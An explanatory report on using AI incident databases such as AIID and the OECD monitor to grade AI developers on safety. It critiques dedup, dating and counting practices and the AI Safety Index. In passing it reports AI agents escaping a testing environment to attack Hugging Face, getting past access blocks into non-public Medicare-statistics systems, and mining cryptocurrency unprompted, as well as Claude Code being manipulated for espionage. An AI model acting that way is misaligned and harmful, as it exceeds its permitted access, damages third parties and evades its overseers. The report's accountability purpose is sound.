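# Using AI Incident Databases to Rate AI Developers on Safety

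## What AI incident databases record and why raters want them

A company safety grade is a published judgement, usually a letter or a score, of how well an AI developer guards against the harm its systems could do. Raters, the organisations that award these grades, can get much of what they need from safety policies, test results and a company's answers to a questionnaire. These documents set out what a company has undertaken to do. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when one of its systems goes wrong, so raters also need a record of events.

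AI incident databases are the closest thing to such a record that the public can consult. Their editors or software gather news articles, court filings and other published documents about harm involving AI systems and group them by event. In July 2026, for instance, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, over three days. One of the databases belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its entry on the attack, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), reports that OpenAI failed to notice for days. Outsiders can't tell from a developer's promise to monitor agents under test whether the monitoring works, and they may find out only from an incident like this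 one.

Events enter a database only when somebody publishes something about them, which limits their value as evidence. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that databases built from news capture only a fraction of the harm AI does and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A company can therefore have a short record because it is careful or because nobody reported its incidents.

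### Incidents, hazards and issues

Two databases can give very different incident counts for the same company because they define an incident differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the two main databases' definitions differ on events that nearly caused harm.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). In October 2026, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and its founder, Sean McGregor, issued the second version of the editors' rules, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The guide defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people ..." in which an AI system is implicated. Under the editors' but-for test, a system is implicated unless the particular harm would probably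 have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. The system need not be the main cause. But if a company's AI programme exposes employees' data through ordinary faulty access controls, the database excludes the leak because no AI component caused it. Raters therefore can't use the database to judge how carefully a company handles data in general.

Under these rules, an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors treat it as near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. This is reasonable for a collection of failures, though it also means that cases where a developer's safeguards worked tend to go unrecorded.

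AIID uses a separate category, "issue", for an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". For example, a paper demonstrating a theoretical attack on a class of models is an issue until someone uses the attack on a real target.

The OECD divides the ground differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

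- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. On a strict reading, a near miss is therefore a hazard, whereas AIID would count it as an incident. The OECD does not always apply its definition this strictly. In December 2026, its database labelled a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, even though bank staff and police stepped in before the 81-year-old man targeted had lost any money.

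The hazard label also covers much more than near misses. Of the first 17 entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 5 December 2026, 11 were labelled hazards, including a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and Tesla's plans for worldwide autonomous driving. Two weeks earlier, the OECD had given the same label to a demonstration by about 100 people on the day of Anthropic's stock-market flotation. A rater who counted every search result for "Anthropic" would mark the company down partly because people had protested against it.

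### Reports and entries, with an example

A report, in AIID's vocabulary, is one source document, such as a news article or a regulator's notice. An entry is the numbered record that stands for the event itself, and it may hold many reports. (Atherton and McGregor's own term for an entry is "incident ID".)

One case shows how these terms fit together. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AIID lists this as Incident 1707, dated 18 June 2026. AIID's *Government of Australia* page, which lists incidents that affected that government, showed five reports under the entry in mid-October. By 19 November AIID had six reports, but still counted them as one incident. Under their rules, the editors treat a lawsuit,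 an official inquiry or an apology as a later stage of the same event and add it as a further report. If a researcher had only shown in a laboratory that agents of this type can get round access blocks, AIID would have recorded an issue and the OECD would probably have recorded a hazard.

The OECD's database also lists the Medicare episode as an incident but dates it 20 November, apparently because the press was then covering the recommendations that followed. The two databases' summaries also differ on what the agent accessed, which would matter to a rater. In the OECD's summary, the agent "accessed Australia's Medicare data without authentication". In AIID's, Australian officials describe an agent that opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, with no known access to personal Medicare information. Someone who read only the OECD's summary would probably think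 the breach was more serious than it was.

### How the databases collect their material

McGregor began work on AIID in late 2018. According to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*, it launched publicly in November 2020. Anyone may submit a report. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, that AI is implicated, that the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and that the event does not already have an entry. If the report passes, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters and fills in the remaining fields, which include the alleged developer and the alleged deployer of the system.

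The AI Incident Database (AIID) is crowd-sourced under its rules, and Booth (2026) described it that way in TIME, but its contents depend considerably on what one editor, Atherton, chooses to research. The database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous submitters together and 93 for the next named contributor. Between May and July 2026, AIID gained 148 entries, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to work back through the local press there. Five consecutive entries from the same months, Incidents 1487 to 1491, link ChatGPT to violence or threatened violence, although the events run from February 2025 to April 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) tells readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm involved a particular company. A plot of OpenAI's entries by the date they were added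 would show a bad quarter for the company, partly because of what an editor chose to research.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) draws only on news reports, and the OECD mentions no human editor when it describes the process. As of September 2025, the process worked as follows:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into clusters. AIM takes the clusters that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
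2. A small language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) discards the clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the majority can overturn the first label. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles come out as hazards.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and the metadata, such as harm type and severity, from three articles by different outlets, with preference for the higher-ranked outlets in each country.
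5. Software looks for existing entries with similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with one of them.

The last step sometimes fails. For example, the Hugging Face attack also appears in a separate OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). The sorting has evidently changed since September 2025. Explanations attached to entries in December 2026 refer to two further categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which are missing from the published method, so raters who cite that method for recent entries are using a slightly outdated description.

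The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID and uses language models to classify them under five taxonomies, which let users sort incidents by risk, cause and severity. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether models can classify incidents as consistently as people. The MIT AI Risk Repository tags about half of all incidents as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos, or fabricated footage of real people. Much of the database therefore records what fraudsters and other abusers did, which reflects on a developer's conduct only to the extent that its product made the abuse possible or easy.

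AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is an independent public repository that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. Its contributors log controversies as well as harmful events, so its scope is wider than AIID's.

The collections differ greatly in size. AIID's numbering had reached at least 1707 by mid-October 2026, which may slightly overstate the number of live entries because editors retire duplicates. It has grown faster in recent years. Globaia, citing the Stanford AI Index 2026, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. AIM held about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 19,273 on 21 November, an increase of about 28 a day. At that rate, AIM adds as many entries in less than a week as AIID added from May to July. Some of the gap exists because AIM also counts hazards. The rest is presumably because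 AIM searches the world's press automatically, while AIID has a handful of people reading submissions. The MIT tracker covers the same incidents as AIID, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### What the makers intend and what they disclaim

McGregor took the idea for AIID from aviation, where investigators archive and study past accidents to keep the industry from repeating them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that such a system depends on a blameless culture, in which a first failure is "an opportunity to learn, not an occasion for punishment". A safety grade is a mild form of punishment, so using the database to rate developers conflicts somewhat with that culture.

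How much harm this does depends on where the information came from. McGregor observes that companies know the most about their own failures but are the least likely to share them, because a written account of harm may come out in a lawsuit. Most AIID entries are based on journalism, court papers or official documents, which would exist whatever the company wanted, so grading companies on them does little harm to the learning system. Grading them on voluntary disclosures, such as OpenAI's notice to the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion, can do more. If raters mark a company down for what it discloses but cannot mark down a rival that kept quiet, they give every company another reason to stay silent.

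The OECD presents AIM as an evidence base for policy discussion. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses AIM to track how press attention shifts among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. AIM's subtitle, "Automated media discourse monitor", is accurate. Raters should therefore be cautious, because a rise in AIM's entries on a company mainly shows that newspapers are writing about the company.

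Neither organisation vouches for the truth of its entries. Atherton and McGregor state that AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. They add that "implicated" does not mean that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. Editors use wording to show whether an allegation has been established. They write "allegedly" for a pending lawsuit, still describe the wrongdoing as alleged after a settlement without admission, and state a finding by a court or regulator as fact. These words give a rater only a rough first guide to the strength of the evidence. For example, the title of Incident 1707 still includes "reportedly", although Australian officials had described the intrusion themselves.

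The OECD warns that it neither guarantees nor independently verifies the accuracy, completeness or validity of the third-party information in AIM. It also asks users not to report that information as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. If a rating cites "OECD data" on a company, readers may think an intergovernmental body checked the facts, even if the data is a language model's summary of three news articles.

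### The OECD's common reporting framework

Part of the trouble is that nobody has to describe an incident in a standard format, though the OECD has proposed one. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes: AIID, AIM, the OECD's portal of product recalls and its framework for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to cover details those 10 miss. The 29 criteria fall under eight headings, from harm details to the AI model and its task. The framework is meant to help countries collect comparable reports while deciding for themselves how to respond.

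Only seven of the framework's 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the name and version of the AI system, and the name of the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional, so a report can satisfy the framework without identifying a company.

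This omission is defensible for the purpose Perset and colleagues had in mind. A ministry can track whether voice-cloning fraud is spreading without knowing the vendor's name, and a shorter compulsory form probably brings in more reports. The framework also lets countries make further criteria mandatory. But the omission is a serious problem for a rater, and AIM already has a similar one. Its public list labels each entry by industry, harm type, affected group and several other attributes, but not by company, so a rater has to search the titles and summaries for a name that the language model may have left out.

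## How existing company ratings and trackers use incidents

Organisations that grade or track AI companies use incidents in two ways. For its safety grades, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, writes up a company's incidents and responses as a case file and asks experts to judge it. The MIT tracker and AIID instead publish counts of the entries that name each company. The current case file contains some careless errors, but it is still the better basis for a grade. The counts depend heavily on how editors label entries, and readers can easily mistake the total from which the percentages are calculated.

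### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a report card that comes out about twice a year. It grades nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a topic, such as bug bounties or whistleblowing policy, on which the institute's staff list facts about each company. Staff gathered these facts until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered.

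A panel of seven outside experts in AI and its governance then read the evidence. Each expert graded some or all of the domains, giving each company one letter grade per domain rather than grading the indicators separately. The institute averaged these grades into domain scores, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. It set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, and it keeps the individual grades confidential.

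Two of the 37 indicators are new, both in a domain called Current Harms. "Major Safety Incidents & Response" covers publicly reported incidents involving a company's AI products in which serious harm happened or could have happened, and the company's response. The other new indicator covers military use. The remaining seven in the domain are four sets of safety benchmarks (standard tests of model behavior) and one indicator each on watermarking, user privacy and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

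### What the incident sheet contains

The experts received a grading sheet for each indicator. The sheet on incidents is three pages long and covers the events below. The grades are for Current Harms as a whole.

| Company | Events in the incident sheet | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Espionage campaign that used Claude Code; alleged role of Claude in a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran | B- |
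| OpenAI | Alleged ChatGPT advice before poisonings in South Korea and a shooting at Florida State University; no warning to police before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada; lawsuits over the deaths of two teenagers | C |
| Google DeepMind | Five settled lawsuits over chatbots made by Character.AI, a separate company; a lawsuit over Gemini and a user's suicide | C |
| Meta | Minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots; $375 million in civil penalties in New Mexico | D- |
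| Z.ai | Collection of more user data than users had authorised | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training without instruction | C- |
| xAI | Mass generation of sexualised images by Grok, some of them depicting children | F |
| DeepSeek | A user database left open to the internet; cyberattacks on its service | D- |
| Mistral | Theft of source code and training data by hackers | F |

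The fuller rows show the main advantage of a case file: reviewers can follow a company's decisions. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. According to the reports that the Future of Life Institute collected, 12 OpenAI employees had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI instead banned the account, eight months before the attack, and failed to detect a second account that the suspect then opened. Afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company relaxed its criteria for referring users to the police. A reviewer can judge each of these steps, which would appear in a count only as a single incident.

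With a case file, a panel can also credit a company for a good response. Alibaba's firewall caught the agent that was mining cryptocurrency, and Alibaba's researchers described the episode in a paper. The panel credited the company for having "properly addressed it". A simple incident count would have lowered Alibaba's rating because it disclosed the episode, which is the problem McGregor's blameless culture is meant to avoid.

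The sheet links to 35 different pages. Twenty are news or magazine articles, and seven are the companies' own posts, papers and notices. The other eight are a mixture:

- two pages on a website about lawsuits;
- a press release from a law centre that represents plaintiffs;
- a press release from New Mexico's justice department;
- a security firm's research post;
- a commentary on Medium;
- a Wikipedia article;
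- one AIM entry, on the theft from Mistral.

None of the links lead to AIID, although AIID already had an entry on Tumbler Ridge. The entry is number 1375, and Atherton reports that the database added numbers 1362 to 1470 between February and April 2026. Much of the sheet's content comes from lawsuits, but the sheet links to no complaints or judgments, so the reviewers read about the cases through journalists, lawyers and company spokespeople. Every lawsuit in the sheet is against an American company. This may be partly because American companies cause more harm, but Americans also sue readily and their press covers the cases closely.

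### Different kinds of event in one list

The sheet does not separate different kinds of event. Grok produced the sexualised images at its users' request. In the espionage case, attackers whom Anthropic described as a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 targets. Anthropic detected them, banned the accounts and published a report. Mistral was the victim of a theft. A theft may well show that a company's security is weak, but that is a different failing from selling a product that harms its users, and a reviewer who gives one overall grade has to decide how the two compare.

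Some entries would probably fail AIID's but-for test. The exposed DeepSeek database held over a million records, including users' chats, and anyone could open it without a password, but no AI component caused this serious lapse. The New Mexico penalties might also fail the test. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and before the trial Meta had asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The panel cited the $375 million figure against Meta even though the sheet doesn't show whether the judge agreed, so readers can't tell how much the penalties had to do with AI, if anything.

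The wording is less careful than AIID's. Two of the headings in OpenAI's row are "Chatbot provides operational uplift for violent crime" and "Chatbot leads to wrongful deaths and self-harm". Both present as fact what prosecutors and families allege, and the second also appears in Google's row. The text under the headings uses words like "alleging", but a reviewer comparing nine companies may remember the headings better. The account of Tumbler Ridge, under the violent crime heading, is mostly about OpenAI's failure to alert the police and contains little about any help from ChatGPT.

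### Errors in the sheet

DeepSeek's row dates the cyberattacks to January 2026, but the Reuters article behind the entry appeared on 27 January 2025. The sources for the exposed database are also from 2025, so the sheet contains no DeepSeek incident from 2026. Reviewers who trusted the printed date would have thought the attacks were a few months old, when they were 16 months old.

The sheet has other wrong dates. It puts the Florida State shooting in 2026, while the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page dates it to 17 April 2025. It also gives 2026 for the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, although the index's own bibliography includes an August 2025 Guardian article about the case.

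A more consequential error is in Alibaba's row, which lists emergency measures, such as a 24-hour duty roster and tested procedures for withdrawing a model, and attributes them to the company survey. Alibaba did not return the survey, and the list matches Z.ai's answers, so the row apparently describes Z.ai's safeguards. Elsewhere the Future of Life Institute praises Z.ai for its "incident-response infrastructure", which suggests that someone read the answers correctly, but it is unclear whether all the reviewers did. The mistake may have contributed to the praise for Alibaba's handling of its agent.

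These errors matter more in a case file because most companies have only one or two events, and reviewers may rely heavily on each. None of the errors would matter much in a collection of 1,700 entries. Checking every date and survey answer against its source would take a careful person perhaps a day.

### How much the incidents count towards a grade

If the nine indicators in Current Harms had equal weight, and the six domains did too, the incident record would make up 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54 of the overall score, or about 1.9%. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, so the best possible incident record would add 4.3/54, or about 0.08 points, compared with the worst. That could still affect a company's grade, because three companies finished less than 0.08 points below the next grade up: OpenAI was about 0.02 points short of a C+, Anthropic 0.04 short of a B- and xAI 0.05 short of a D-.

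The incident indicator's actual weight in a company's score is unknown. Its domain counts for a sixth of the score, because the Future of Life Institute averages the six domains equally. The indicator's one-ninth share of that domain is only an assumption, since reviewers decided for themselves what to emphasise within a domain and the institute publishes no record of their choices. The indicator could therefore have contributed anything from nothing to a sixth (16.7%) of a company's score. Its weight may also differ between companies. The institute notes that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, even though all nine companies have a row on the subject. Reviewers may have treated incidents the same way.

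There is some evidence that incidents counted for more than a ninth, at least for xAI. Its model and Google DeepMind's had identical average scores on three of the four sets of benchmarks, and xAI's did better on the fourth:

| Benchmark average | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HELM AIR (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
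| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 57.70 | 47.10 |

Yet Google DeepMind received a C for Current Harms and xAI an F. Google's much better watermarking must explain some of the difference, and reviewers may have judged the two companies' military work differently. But the criticism of xAI that the institute quotes under Current Harms is about Grok's images. The institute also writes that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results.

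Mistral, by contrast, received an F even though its only entry is an attack in which it was the victim, presumably because it had the worst average on all four sets of benchmarks among the eight companies with results. A Current Harms grade is therefore a poor guide to a company's incident record. The only evidence of what the panel thought of the incidents is the few comments that the institute chose to publish.

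Some incidents enter the index more than once. The Minab strike appears under both incidents and military use, and Z.ai's excessive data collection appears under both incidents and user privacy. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign also appears in another domain, Information Sharing, where a separate indicator covers how openly companies report serious incidents. The same event can therefore lower a company's grade in one domain and raise it in another. This seems right for incidents that a company discloses voluntarily, because the company gets some credit for its openness but is still judged on the harm.

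### What the index concedes about its evidence

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence on harm is incomplete. It quotes a reviewer who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". It lists effects that benchmarks miss, including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, wrongful deaths, and damage to education and the environment, and says that many of these are hard to quantify, attribute or compare across companies. It concludes that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm". It also can't verify companies' official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful.

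The index probably understates harm by a larger proportion for some companies than for others. This is a more serious problem for a rater than a uniform proportional shortfall, which would not change the ranking. Mistral's row, for instance, may be short only because few people write about the company in English. The institute states that its staff applied consistent search protocols to all nine companies, but it does not describe the protocols or give a threshold for "serious" harm.

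The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's C does not reflect the Medicare intrusion or the attack on Hugging Face, because both came after the 3 June cut-off. Someone who looks up the grade in December 2026 without checking the cut-off date would miss two of the most relevant incidents in the company's history.

### Counting incidents by developer

The MIT tracker takes in everything in AIID, which avoids the problem of a rater's staff selecting incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers* page lists OpenAI first, with 14% of incidents, and Meta second, with 10%. These are shares of incidents since 2015 in which the developer was one of the ten most frequently reported, not of all AI incidents.

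The same page states that the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents, and "unknown" is probably one of the ten. If all ten were named developers, with OpenAI at 14% and Meta at 10%, the other eight would have to average 9.5% each to reach 100%. Nearly all of them would then be level with Meta, which is hard to believe. If "unknown" does make up almost half of the total, OpenAI accounts for a little over a quarter of the incidents with a named developer, and Meta for about a fifth. Both sets of figures would be correct, but a rater who quoted 14% without explaining that the total includes unknown developers would understate OpenAI's share of incidents with a named developer by about half.

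OpenAI's share could also change for purely clerical reasons. Atherton and McGregor now expect AIID's editors to check that an entry has no routine "Unknown" tags. If the editors also remove these tags from old entries, and the tracker then excludes incidents with an empty developer field, OpenAI's share could nearly double with no new incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that incidents associated with OpenAI rose sharply in 2023, after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. The obvious explanation is that far more people were using its products. An incident count alone doesn't show whether a rise came from greater usage or from a decline in the company's care, so any rating that uses incident counts needs to adjust for usage.

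These developer figures are undated and seem to come from an earlier stage of the project. The tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents but gives no shares by developer in its text. There the Initiative warns that reporting is voluntary and therefore subject to sampling bias, that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study of the classifications, and that users should treat the patterns as indicative. The warning matters because Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have both used the tracker's results, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository.

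### Counts on AIID's own pages

AIID has a page for every "entity", its term for any person, organisation, group or product that editors tag in an incident. Its entity index gives each one's number of incidents by role. Atherton and McGregor warn that these counts "reflect current tagging practice and may change after retrospective cleanup", so a published count is of little use without a date. They also advise researchers who use a downloaded copy to record its date and check important findings against the live site.

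A rater could misread the page on OpenAI even with accurate numbers. The page groups incidents under separate headings by whether OpenAI was both developer and deployer, only the developer, or a harmed party. Tumbler Ridge and the Florida State shooting are under the first heading, so a rater would miss both by looking only at "Incidents involved as Developer", which sounds like the right heading for rating a developer.

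Adding up the incidents under all the headings causes a different error, because it counts cases in which the company was a victim. The incidents listed as harming OpenAI include one in which a criminal network, Storm-2139, allegedly used stolen credentials to generate deepfakes. Adding up the headings can also count the same event twice. The AI Incident Database lists Microsoft as developer, deployer and harmed party in Incident 503, which covers threats that its Bing chatbot reportedly made to users. But discarding every incident listed as harming a company can exclude incidents that its own models caused. The database lists the Hugging Face attack among those that harmed OpenAI, although OpenAI's own models carried it out.

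Old tags also make company counts less reliable. Under the current rules, a product such as ChatGPT belongs in the field for implicated systems, and its maker in the field for developers. But the records of two incidents, one about a Colorado lawyer's invented citations and one about Amazon listings with ChatGPT error messages for titles, list ChatGPT as a developer. Both incidents appear on OpenAI's page, so editors have evidently tagged the company as well. Any incident tagged only with the product's name would be missing from the company's count.

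Pages also list "related entities", which are those that appear in any role in the same incident as the page's subject. A company that editors tag often can have hundreds. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers not to infer ownership, partnership or control from these listings. Vanderbilt University, for example, is on OpenAI's page because its staff apparently used ChatGPT to draft a message about a mass shooting.

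Each entry also shows how many reports the incident has, but raters should not use this number as a measure of importance. Among the leading entries on OpenAI's page, the incident with the most reports, 58, involves a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The Florida State shooting, in which two people died, has 46. Ranking by reports would therefore make the false citations the worse event. Counting incidents would give both events the same weight, along with a third entry in which a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

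Anyone can repeat a count of incidents, and the result doesn't depend on what a rater's staff happened to remember. It therefore makes sense to use AIID as a checklist when compiling a case file on a company. The Future of Life Institute could search the database for each company, decide which entries are serious enough to include, and publish a list of the ones it left out.

### Ratings that leave incidents out

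Two other well-known ratings appear not to use incident records, based on the Future of Life Institute's descriptions of them. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies on their published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that was last updated in September 2025, evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. SaferAI comes closer to using incident records, since its criteria for risk governance include whether a company is open about its incidents.

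This is a reasonable choice for a rating of written policies, as long as readers don't take a high rank to mean that a company has caused little harm. Because of this choice, though, neither rating can be used to check how the index treats incidents. The ratings overlap on other subjects, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for one domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for another.

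## Assembling a company's record and removing duplicates

Raters who want incidents to affect a company's rating must first list each company's incidents. Most of that work is deciding which records describe the same event. Errors here can easily exceed any real difference between two companies. In one search for chatbot incidents, 77 database entries were reduced to three cases.

The procedure is the same whether the list will become a case file or a count:

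1. Fix the period and the kinds of event to include.
2. Search each database for the company and for its products and models by name.
3. Save a dated copy of everything the search returns.
4. Pool the records from the different databases.
5. Decide which records describe the same event, and keep one line for each event.

### Setting the question and searching

"Serious incidents at OpenAI in 2025" is too vague an instruction, because two people following it would produce different lists. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For a company, the question might be, "In how many conversations in 2025 where users told the company's chatbot about suicidal thoughts did the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them?" If many records match part of the question and very few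 match all of it, the question is probably too narrow.

To apply the timeframe, a rater also needs a rule for dating incidents. AIID's editors use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, and otherwise the date of a lawsuit, a first public report or an article. AIM seems to date incidents by their press coverage, which would explain why it lists the Medicare intrusion in November and AIID lists it in June. A rater who grades companies every six months and searches both databases could count that intrusion against OpenAI twice.

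*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with what companies had told investors beforehand, which required a date for each incident. The paper used the date the harm began if the records gave it, and otherwise the database's own date. A starting date was available for 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents in the main comparison. A rater can therefore expect to rely on the database's date, which is weaker evidence of when the harm began, for almost half of a company's record.

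Waiting before searching also makes sense, because reports of an event can appear long after it. The script that Mengesha and colleagues wrote to search the databases leaves three months between the end of a period and the search. A search made then will still miss incidents that AIID's editors add later, when they work back through old newspapers.

AIM has no company field, so raters have to guess which words appear in a title or summary. For Google, they would need to search for at least Alphabet, DeepMind, Gemini and Bard (Gemini's earlier name). In AIID, raters can start with the database's page for the company, but it shows only the incidents that editors have tagged. Raters can also search for alternate spellings, case names, locations and distinctive phrases from the source, as Atherton and McGregor advise editors to do when checking for an existing entry.

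AIM can't be downloaded in bulk, and its website exports at most 100 results at a time. Mengesha and colleagues worked around this limit by searching one date range at a time and combining the files. Anyone who uses this method should check any file with exactly 100 rows, since it is probably missing some results, and should remove duplicate rows caused by overlapping date ranges.

The dated copy matters because AIID's records change. When an editor merges two tags for the same company, the software rewrites every reference to the deleted tag, and the merge can't be undone through the ordinary interface. A company's count can therefore rise even though no new incident has occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues used a copy of AIID from 1 September 2026 and copies of AIM and AIAAIC from 8 September. If a company disputes its total, a rater who has published such dates and kept the files can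 show exactly which records were counted.

### What AIID treats as one event

AIID's editors keep one entry per event and attach later articles, lawsuits and recalls to it as further reports. Repeated failures are harder to count. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) considered a facial recognition system at a military checkpoint that misidentifies one person after another. If every misidentification were reported, giving each its own entry would soon overwhelm the editors. The paper therefore introduced the variant, a separate event that involves the same system, the same causes and similar harm as an incident already in the database. Editors can collect variants under the original entry. The paper also proposed a numbering scheme in which AIID:23.4 would mean the fourth variant of Incident 23.

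Under the current guide, an event normally has to meet all three conditions to be a variant. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, the editors are more likely to link the two as related incidents. They may also give a repeated event its own entry when merging it with the first would hide a difference in the place, the people or the official response. So the same five failures could appear as one numbered entry or as five, depending on an editor's judgement.

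If a database groups variants of a failure under one entry, a rater who counts entries would be lenient with a company whose product keeps failing in the same way. Counting every variant as a new incident would be too harsh, since a single unrepaired defect could outweigh everything else in the company's record. It seems better to list the failure once, with the number and dates of its known occurrences. The dates show whether the failures continued after the company knew about them, which is probably the most useful information the variants provide.

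A campaign can be counted twice even when the editors follow their rules. They may give one entry to a coordinated operation with the same actors, tools, targets and aim, and a second entry to one part of it if that part has, for example, its own date, victim or consequences. The same article may support both entries. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 targets would be one incident, but if one of the targets later published a full account of its own breach, the rules would let the editors add another. A rater should then count either the campaign or its parts, not both. Editors are supposed to link such entries as related incidents, so it is worth checking those links before adding up the incidents.

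Some sources describe no particular event. McGregor and colleagues gave the example of a news story about the risks deepfakes pose to online relationships, which they did not accept as an incident because it lacked a specific case. Under the current guide, editors should likewise file a study of a general pattern as an issue. Composite entries, which describe a pattern or many cases at once, still get into AIID, and many more into AIM.

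### How AIM groups articles and why it splits events

AIM's grouping is automatic, and a rater needs to know how it works to see why one event so often has several entries. Once AIM's models have accepted a cluster of news articles and summarised it, the OECD's published method groups it as follows:

1. Software turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and finds the ten existing AIM entries whose summaries have the most similar embeddings.
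2. A language model reads the candidates and decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, AIM creates a new entry.
3. For four days after the event, AIM goes on fetching articles from the same cluster and adding them to the entry.

The OECD chose a four-day window to catch the peak of media coverage, and it warns that articles appearing later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A later article enters AIM in a new cluster, so it joins the old entry only if the software ranks that entry among the ten nearest and the model then matches the two.

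This is likely to fail for two reasons. An entry's summary dates from when AIM created the entry, so the old entry may describe a teenager's death while the new cluster is about a court hearing. And if AIM already holds a dozen entries about lawsuits against chatbot companies, the ten nearest entries may all be about other people's lawsuits. A death that leads to a complaint, a hearing and a settlement over two years could end up as four entries.

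This hardly matters to someone using AIM to follow press attention, but it seriously biases a rating, because the extra entries go to companies whose incidents stay in the news. An American developer facing a long trial will get more of them than a developer whose incident was covered for only two days.

### The self-harm search

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for conversations in which an AI system encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025. A language model first sorted the entries, and the researchers then looked through the matches.

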